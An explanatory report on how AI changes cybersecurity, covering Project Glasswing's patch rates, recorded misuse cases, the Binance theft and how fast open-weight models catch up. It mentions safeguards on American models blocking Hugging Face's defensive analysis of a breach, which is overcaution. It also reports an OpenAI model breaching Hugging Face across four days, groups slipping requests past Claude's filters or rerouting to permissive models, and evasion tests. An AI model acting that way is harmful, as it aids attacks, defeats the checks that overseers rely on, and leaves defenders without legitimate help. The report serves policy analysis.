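The larger number is still probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, and maintainers usually publish such an entry together with a fix. VulnCheck also relied on the ledger for its most striking claim, that Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates in two months but only 15 fixes. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the same period.

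Removing duplicates from the count can also raise a patch rate without any new repairs. In its November update, Anthropic marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them. If all of them were still in the total of reported flaws, the rate would be about 9% instead of 12.4%. Removing duplicates is correct, but it may account for part of the apparent improvement since May.

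### Why repair fell behind

Checking candidate flaws was the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 candidates in six months, or about 1,000 a month. Claude was flagging new ones several times as fast. At 1,000 a month, reviewers would need more than two years to clear the November backlog, even if the scanning stopped.

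Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Reports go out faster this way, but maintainers have to check them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. By 2 November, the dashboard counted only 3,225 direct reports, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Apparently about a third of the unreviewed reports had described a flaw that Anthropic had already found or later withdrew.

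The data-transfer tool curl shows what the extra work looks like. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner in one email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

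Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. Either figure could be taken as the scanner's accuracy. The curl project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to analyse a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs had still not been dealt with.

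In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. It was curl's first flaw at that level since 2023, and in a weekly email Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding it. Mythos Preview's scan in the spring had found only one minor flaw. If the serious flaw was already in the code by then, the scan missed it, and its result was a poor guide to what remained.

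Maintainers also receive reports from people outside Project Glasswing who use AI models. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes all of curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript projects. September was still the team's busiest month so far, with 34 published vulnerabilities, even though the team was closed for almost half the month.

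Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. According to the company's progress report, serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch. An average like this can normally include only flaws that have already been patched. Most had not been patched in May, and including them would raise the average.

### The objections and Anthropic's replies

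In June the security expert Bruce Schneier called the shortage of patches "weird" and the data "fishy". He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

Anthropic's progress report gave three reasons for the low number of patches, the first of which was normal delay. By convention, researchers give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, and in May most of the reports were less than 90 days old. This was a reasonable explanation then. But even if all 629 patches counted by November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 reported by that date. At least 60% of those reports therefore had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them were probably duplicates or false alarms, since 1,129 reports had been sent without review, but normal delay can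 no longer be the main explanation.

The second reason was that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic scans code with Claude to find such fixes but thinks it misses some. This would make the true patch rate higher than the published one, though nobody outside Anthropic can estimate by how much. The third reason, Anthropic conceded, was that its reports were adding to the load on people who already had too much to do.

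Another reply is that the public totals leave out partners' repairs to their own products, which may be most of what the programme has achieved. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, though the progress report does not give the number it fixed. These companies employ the people who write the patches and can tell them what to do first.

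Anthropic's own figures suggest that this matters more than the choice of model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. In the months up to 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity and difficulty, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that access to the restricted model was not what limited repairs in open-source projects. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says it checked each of its 120 findings in 15 projects before reporting them and that maintainers have fixed 80%. The checking may have helped, as may the small number of reports per project, which averaged eight.

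Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding in the ledger, a kind of digital fingerprint, and releases the full text only after the disclosure period. Anyone can then check that the text matches the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the finding is real or serious, so Schneier's complaint about missing details still applies to most of the list.

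Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. One of his readers replied that without the data he couldn't know that either. The reader was right, and the Glasswing totals don't settle the question, because Anthropic has not published a comparison in which another model searched the same code with the same budget. Benchmarks and the jump in spending on searches, discussed in the previous section, don't settle it either.

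The most serious objection is that a long list of unfixed flaws is dangerous. Searching for flaws doesn't create them, but someone could steal the list, and other people can find the same flaws independently. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so others are already finding some of the same flaws, and attackers can too. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

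Releasing a patch is also risky, because the change shows where the flaw was. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which makes a period of secrecy less useful, according to a summary in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for fixing serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period gives attackers less time to find a flaw before users hear of it, but it also gives overloaded maintainers a third of the usual time to fix it, so it could easily make projects run by volunteers less secure.

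### Defensive uplift without a control group

Glasswing is good evidence that current models can find real flaws faster than people can deal with them. It is much weaker evidence of how far AI improves security overall, because finding more flaws may not lead to many more repairs. Suppose a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and used to receive reports of eight. If a model now reports 50 a month, discoveries rise about sixfold, but repairs rise only from eight to ten. If the reports exaggerate severity, the ten they fix may not be the most dangerous.

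The programme had no control group of similar organisations searching their code over the same months, with the same money and staff but without Mythos Preview. Most of the evidence compares partners with their own past. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and Mozilla's 271 fixes were over ten times what it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A better model may well explain much of these increases, but partners probably also put more money and staff into the search.

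After Mythos Preview scanned curl in the spring, volunteers looked for more flaws, and curl's next release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. A before-and-after comparison would credit all 18 to Glasswing, although they came from a volunteer effort prompted by the publicity. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's 45 reports, someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems, in which case the programme only found them sooner.

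Fewer successful attacks would be better evidence of defensive uplift than more patches, but here too there is no baseline for comparison. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how often attackers exploit equally severe flaws found by others, and how quickly users installed the patches for both groups.

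## What recorded misuse shows about real uplift

Records of real misuse are the only direct evidence of actual harm, but they are weaker evidence of uplift because they describe what someone did with AI without showing what the same person would have done without it.

### How misuse comes to light

AI developers can monitor their users with automated filters that flag suspicious requests. Investigators then read the conversations, sometimes while an operation is still being planned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of such cases at Anthropic by attack technique. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic had banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. These figures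 cover only the accounts Anthropic caught. A request for malware is easier to recognise than a request for help with a convincing email, so toolmaking probably makes up a larger share of the bans than of the misuse.

Developers also can't see what an operation does once it leaves their platform. For its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic had to rely on public research and other companies' data to learn what happened to propaganda that users had written with Claude.

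Victims, and the security firms that investigate break-ins for them, can see what happened on the network but not what the attacker asked a chatbot. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* warns that AI can also remove clues to an attacker's identity, such as language mistakes and a programmer's personal habits. Police can sometimes link chatbot use to an attack by seizing a suspect's computer and obtaining the AI company's logs, but court records often appear years later and cover only people who were caught through carelessness or bad luck.

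Security companies publish threat-intelligence reports that combine evidence from many customers. CSIS cites one from CrowdStrike, in which attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This could mean AI led to more attacks, or that more existing attackers started using AI. If a gang that already made 100 attacks a year began translating its emails with a chatbot, the count of AI-enabled attacks could rise by 100 while the number of victims stayed the same.

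The largest gap in the record is the use of open-weight models on private machines, where the developer can't see the requests. Anthropic found traces of this kind of use only because the same people also used Claude. One Chinese defence researcher had connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. In another case, a client ran a finished system with a language model on its own premises, so banning the account that had helped build the system didn't stop the client from using it. People who use only local models, who may well be the most careful, leave no such traces.

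### What the AI added in particular cases

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It describes the cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

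One was a Russian-speaking espionage group that wanted intelligence on Ukraine, its diplomats and its drone suppliers. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. AI agents prepared deceptive emails, organised stolen data and rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Russian state hackers ran operations like this long before chatbots existed, so the AI probably mostly added speed. Anthropic argues that detecting their malware no longer slows such attackers down as it used to, "at least in theory", but does not compare rebuilding times with and without AI.

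The second actor, a lone French-speaking activist, had far fewer resources. In the spring of 2026, the activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and stole party donors' details and student records, among other data. The activist combined this with data from older breaches and published a service that let people search by name for individuals linked to a political movement. The campaign clearly caused harm, and it shows that one person with AI could do all of this. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but doesn't describe anything this activist did without AI. A skilled programmer working alone might have built the same service more slowly.

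A group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles used Claude in place of human software engineers to write and test guidance software. The group already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Claude seems to have helped a lot with one stage of the project, but no known harm followed. Anthropic's ban did not take away everything the group had gained, because the group still has simulation tools that work without Claude.

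Other developers have documented a North Korean scheme in which workers get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. According to CSIS, the workers used AI to create fake photographs, disguise themselves in video interviews and keep up with three or four jobs at once. OpenAI confirmed that they had used its models for coding assignments and interview preparation. AI seems to let each worker hold more jobs, which bring in money and access to companies' systems. CSIS links the scheme's success to about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Salaries can hardly explain a sum that large, so it almost certainly includes thefts by other North Korean hackers and doesn't measure how much AI added.

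Some of the evidence about terrorist groups comes from interviews. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said the group began using AI years ago. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the study drew on 57 interviews with 27 people, who described dedicated AI units and help with attack planning, explosives and weapons maintenance. Juelich says in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* that observers have "significantly underestimated" terrorists' use of AI.

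The interviews are good evidence that the group used chatbots. Published findings from account monitoring had not shown this. The interviews can't show that the group killed more people as a result. Boko Haram was making bombs more than a decade before ChatGPT, and a former member who remembers getting an answer may not know whether it was correct or whether the group's bomb-makers already knew it. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved in 2024, so their accounts concern much weaker models than today's.

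### Who seems to gain most

In the Anthropic cases where the actors' backgrounds are known, AI mostly made competent people faster or let a few of them do the work of many. Two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The people in the weapons cases had relevant expertise, and those in the five biology cases were working scientists. These cases mostly support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

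CSIS reaches a similar view, citing CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups will benefit most. Such groups know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. However, a collection of notable operations will include a higher share of skilled people than misuse in general does. Skill also isn't always necessary, since one unskilled attacker breached 14 companies with two coding agents.

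Sources disagree more about autonomy. CSIS, writing after the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". By September, Anthropic reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report, though people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. Both may have been right about the evidence they had, since Anthropic's cases run several months later. They agree that attackers use familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software.

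### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, before Binance had explained how, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a commentator's view that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. Three days later, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presented the use of AI as a fact in its headline, but its summary reported only that the FBI blamed North Korea and that security experts "believe" North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets.

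Binance gave its own account on 3 November. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describe that account, in which the attackers used fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own internal AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the use of the victim's AI was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

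"AI was involved" could therefore mean that the thieves prepared with AI, that they misused Binance's AI, or that they would have failed without AI. Binance's account supports only the second. To know whether the thieves needed AI, investigators would have to establish whether there was another way into the same systems. Even if there wasn't, the main lesson might be that Binance had given its tool too much access, which is a different problem from a chatbot making criminals more capable.

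The classification matters because one case can dominate a total. Suppose all other AI-enabled thefts that year came to $1 billion. The total in a database that recorded AI involvement only as yes or no would then be $7.3 billion, with 86% from a single disputed case.

### Why cases can't give an uplift figure

Case reports have no control group, and most failed attempts never appear in them. In both situations in the invented example below, a developer finds and publishes every successful attack that used its model, so it would publish the same 20 cases.

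| | Attempts with AI | Successes with AI | Attempts without AI | Successes without AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a lot | 200 | 20 | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| AI makes no difference | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |

Undetected cases make the count of successes too low, but they can bias the uplift ratio in either direction, depending on whether people who fail are easier or harder to catch than people who succeed.

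Recorded cases of misuse sometimes make it possible to estimate how much human work AI replaced. A Chinese app studio ran a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, and its invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. If a hired writer could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 writers. But without AI, the studio might have run a smaller fraud instead of hiring that many people. The number of messages also does not measure how much money the victims lost.

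Misuse can also produce a lot of content and do little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers. In Anthropic's influence cases, content reached the most real people through state radio and television, which already had an audience.

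Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic described five biology cases in detail, but its search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so the five cases alone would give a more alarming impression. They also support Anthropic's argument that only vetted users should have access to its strongest biology capabilities. This selection doesn't make the cases false, but outsiders can't check what the company left out.

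The same caution applies to reassuring results. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases. This may be because the safeguards were strong, but it may also be because access to Mythos was restricted, Fable had been on sale for only a short time, or misuse went undetected.

### Intent, persistence and choice of target

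Cases are much better than trials at showing how people behave when nobody has assigned them a goal. But without an assigned goal, a person's purpose is often unclear, even to someone who can read every message. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help to detect a coming pandemic or to cause one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, note the same difficulty. They also cite a survey in which national security experts named help for less-skilled actors as the main threat from AI, but none of Anthropic's five biology cases involved a novice.

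Anthropic judged that the uplift in the bird flu case was mainly "clerical", partly because its filters had confined the researcher to weak models. But the help included designing the study and deciding which experiments to prioritise, which most people wouldn't call clerical work. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody else has published an assessment of the messages.

Real users are also more persistent than volunteers. Participants in RAND's trial of cyberattack exercises had only eight hours. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operators returned within days and later changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

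Attackers also choose whom to attack, and many choose whoever is easiest. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report searched huge numbers of apps and websites for exposed passwords and then attacked the organisations those passwords belonged to. A model that fails against a well-defended test network could still do a lot of damage this way. The choice of targets can also limit harm. The Chinese-speaking espionage group used automated tools to study governments around the world, but its operators personally broke into networks only in China. A trial with assigned targets would miss both patterns.

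### Better records and predictions to test

Testing of what AI models can do has advanced faster than reporting on what people do with them, according to a July paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026). The paper describes a plan to combine evidence from several countries and publish a first map of misuse by November. The AI Incident Database, started in 2018, follows the example of aviation and nuclear power, where companies record failures so that others can learn from them. But existing databases rely mostly on media reports and probably capture only a small fraction of incidents, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

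The framework in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (RAND, 2026) counts events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents. A system using this definition would record some failed attempts, but only those that somebody noticed. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers report security incidents to a government agency, which would give providers less control over which incidents become known.

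An article in Lawfare calls for an AI Security Review Board to investigate AI's role in real incidents. It would be modeled on a US cyber review board that the Trump administration dissolved in early 2025. That board could not compel evidence, and a successor would need that power for cases like Binance, where the important facts are in the victim's logs. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one policy analyst objects that companies may resist because reports could expose them to lawsuits, and a supporter replies that taking part would help a company prove it had acted reasonably. Which effect is stronger would depend on who could see the reports.

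None of these proposals would create a control group, but better records of similar attacks made without AI would allow rough comparisons of success rates and losses.

Comparing events with earlier predictions is another way to learn from them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), an interview with co-author Stephen Casper, defines a major event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Casper expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

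This prediction will be hard to test. After an attack, any closed model that had helped would look poorly safeguarded, so someone needs to define "poor" beforehand. If the attackers used an open-weight model on their own computer and investigators never found it, the attack might not count as AI-enabled. The Binance theft doesn't test the prediction, even though it exceeded the billion-dollar threshold within weeks of the paper's publication, because the motive appears to have been money and AI's part in it is disputed.

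## Whether harmful and defensive uses spread at the same pace

Attackers and defenders mostly end up with the same AI abilities, but not at the same time. *Diffusion* is the spread of an ability from the first people who have it to those who regularly use it, and it involves three delays. The *access* delay lasts until a group can get a model with the ability, the *adoption* delay until the group uses the model in its ordinary work, and the *effect* delay until that use has a result in the world, such as a theft or a repaired computer.

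One side can get a capability months before the other and still act too late. Suppose a software company gets early access to a restricted model that finds software flaws. It needs two months to start using the model in its work, and its customers, including a hospital, need another four to receive and install the repairs. A criminal gang has to wait five months for an equally capable open-weight model, but then needs only two weeks to learn to use it and a day to break in. The gang would break into the hospital about two weeks before the repair is installed, despite the company's five-month head start.

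### The case that attackers move first

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. Defenders have to protect every machine, account and entry point, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. AI also speeds up attackers' work more easily than defenders'. Software can search for targets, look for flaws and write deceptive messages very quickly, but checking alerts and installing fixes often requires several teams to coordinate, and a careless fix can shut down the systems it was meant to protect.

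Approval requirements probably widen the gap between how fast harmful and defensive uses spread. A criminal can try a new model the day it comes out, but a bank's security team may need approval from the legal, purchasing and privacy departments before it can give the model any code.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that cost could also favour attackers, because the best results from AI require a lot of computing. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, a company with 20,000 systems would have to spend $20 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick 50 and spend $50,000. Withers adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage can put up with an unreliable model, whereas defenders have to worry about what it might break.

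The cost argument is strongest for things unique to one organisation, such as its network setup. It is weaker for shared software, because one thorough search of a popular program can protect everyone who runs it. Cheaper models also weaken it, because low prices help both sides but should help defenders more, since they have more to check. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

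One flaw may be enough to let an intruder in, but the intruder usually has to take many more steps after that, and a defender may need to notice only one of them. If the defender has a 10% chance of spotting each of 20 independent steps, the intruder completes them all unseen only 12% of the time. This helps only if somebody is watching the network and can respond in time, which many small organisations can't manage.

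### The case for defenders

Developers can give defenders a model before releasing it to anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders also have their own systems' source code and a map of the network, and they can test without having to avoid detection. A supplier can then send one repair to millions of customers.

Defenders' gains can also last, because once everyone has installed a fix, attackers have to find another flaw. But new code can add flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current models can find, and its maintainers remove 20 a month. If new code adds five a month, the flaws will be gone in about seven months, but if it adds 20, the total never falls. A stronger model may also find flaws that the previous one missed, raising the number available to both attackers and defenders.

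In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the cybersecurity scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI favours defenders because it is good at the fast, accurate detection that defence depends on and poor at the creativity and deception that attacks on important targets require. He expects AI to make attacks quicker but not much more likely to achieve their purpose.

His main example is the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, which took 17,600 actions over four days and was noisy enough for the company's AI agents to notice. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since nobody had told the model to break in quietly. The four days of activity also suggest that detecting an intruder doesn't always mean removing it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about half of Irregular's evasion tests, which suggests that deception is still a relative weakness of AI, but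 defenders can hardly rely on it.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Maschmeyer and the National Academies both think attackers will probably benefit before defenders do. An attacker benefits as soon as one attack works, while defenders benefit gradually as repairs accumulate and more organisations install them. Even if both sides start using the same model on the same day and defenders gain more in the end, attackers can be ahead for a while.

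The National Academies compare the present with the years around 2000, when organisations connected to the internet faster than they learned to secure themselves. Better programming practices, a security profession, reporting rules and insurance came later, partly in response to major incidents. The comparison supports the predicted order, but the improvement took years and people suffered a lot of damage first.

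Neither source says how long the attackers' advantage will last, so the prediction is hard to test. The National Academies say the defenders' later advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination. Maschmeyer expects the largest organisations to gain most, because they have the most data for training defensive models, and worries about small and medium-sized businesses. A long-run advantage for defenders could therefore protect large organisations such as banks while leaving small ones such as dental practices vulnerable.

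Withers seems to describe the opposite order, since he argues that AI had on balance helped defenders up to 2025 and might later help attackers more. But he mostly credits older software that recognises malware and unusual activity, so both accounts can be right. One of his conditions for a reversal was AI carrying out whole attacks without human help. In 2026 models did this on test networks, with no human defenders to stop them.

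### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay in access is the easiest to measure. Testers find the closed model that a new open-weight model matches and count the months between them. AISI did this with its simulated networks and with 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to estimate the delay. The newest result is from December, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

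| Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Reported or implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |
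| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

The Epoch AI figure looks longer mostly because Epoch AI appears to count up to October, when it published the estimate, while the other rows count from one model's release to the other's. Counted from release to release, GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind, much like the others. Both methods are reasonable. The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one does, so someone looking for a model between releases faces a longer lag than the release dates suggest.

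Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the index scores are 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the two leading closed models in October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

General ability is a poor guide to the lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of four months in May, shorter than its figure for cybersecurity. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. On a general comparison from 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

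The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave results for Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which suggests it was three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. It had not caught up with any of the leading closed models on a separate benchmark of 41 flaws, where they produced the most serious kind of exploit for 20 flaws on average and it produced none.

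Models first succeed at a task well before they can do it reliably. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly finds that closed models have a smaller lead in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation on course after setbacks. An attacker with a single chance at a particular target needs reliability, while one who can try many targets may be satisfied with one success in ten.

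The danger from open-weight models can grow even if they stay the same number of months behind the best models. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July, but the abilities available to everyone have risen with the frontier. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, open-weight models that are four to seven months behind can complete tasks between about a third and a little over half as long. By the time open-weight models match today's best models, there will be better ones, but the attacks that today's best models make possible will still work on anyone who hasn't improved their defences.

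### What removing the hacking material achieved

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

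| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The released model fails twice as often as the version without the cuts but still solves almost nine-tenths as many tasks. Moonshot gained 57 percentage points between Kimi K3 in July and the uncut version 14 weeks later. At that average pace, the 9.5 points lost to the cuts equal a little over two weeks of progress. The true figure may be closer to a month, because gains usually become harder near the top of a scale.

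The effect on attackers was probably smaller still. They could already choose DeepSeek's open model, so Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to them on this test by only about five points. The method would do more if every leading open-weight developer used it. It might also last longer than training a model to refuse, which people with the weights can often undo. But they can also train the model on new material. Defenders lose something too, because the same knowledge helps them find flaws.

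AISI's December result shows that the cuts gained little time. Even with them, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three networks with stronger security than the institute's older ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

### Who actually gets access first

The open-weight lag measures how long an ability stays under its developer's control, which can differ from how long attackers wait to use it. Most of the attackers Anthropic described in September had used its closed models, sometimes for weeks before it banned them, so they didn't wait at all. Others may wait longer than the lag. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, which is too many to run on an ordinary computer. Someone who can't or won't rent computing from another company has to wait for smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models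 small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

A programme like Glasswing can give defenders a head start only until similarly capable models become available elsewhere. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic, that the programme gave trusted defenders a head start and that similarly capable models had arrived by September with GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, though, and Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's account, the head start lasted about four or five months. Even by November, only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch.

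Some defenders had no head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after the breach at Hugging Face, safeguards on American models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the intrusion, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. In August, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, two months before Anthropic opened its own scanning service to projects that asked. An open-weight release may shorten the wait for a capable model as much for a volunteer maintainer outside the first group of partners as for an attacker.

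### From having a model to using it

There is much less evidence on adoption than on access. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter for security professionals, writes that attackers already use AI where it saves them effort, for instance to improve deceptive emails and copy websites. But as of September he had seen no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, even though models could by then find such flaws. He guesses that attackers still make enough money from years-old flaws and will not do extra work until they have to.

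If he is right, access to a powerful model changes little for many criminals at first, and better basic security could lead them to adopt AI sooner by blocking easier methods. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job for them. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in November could come entirely from old techniques done faster.

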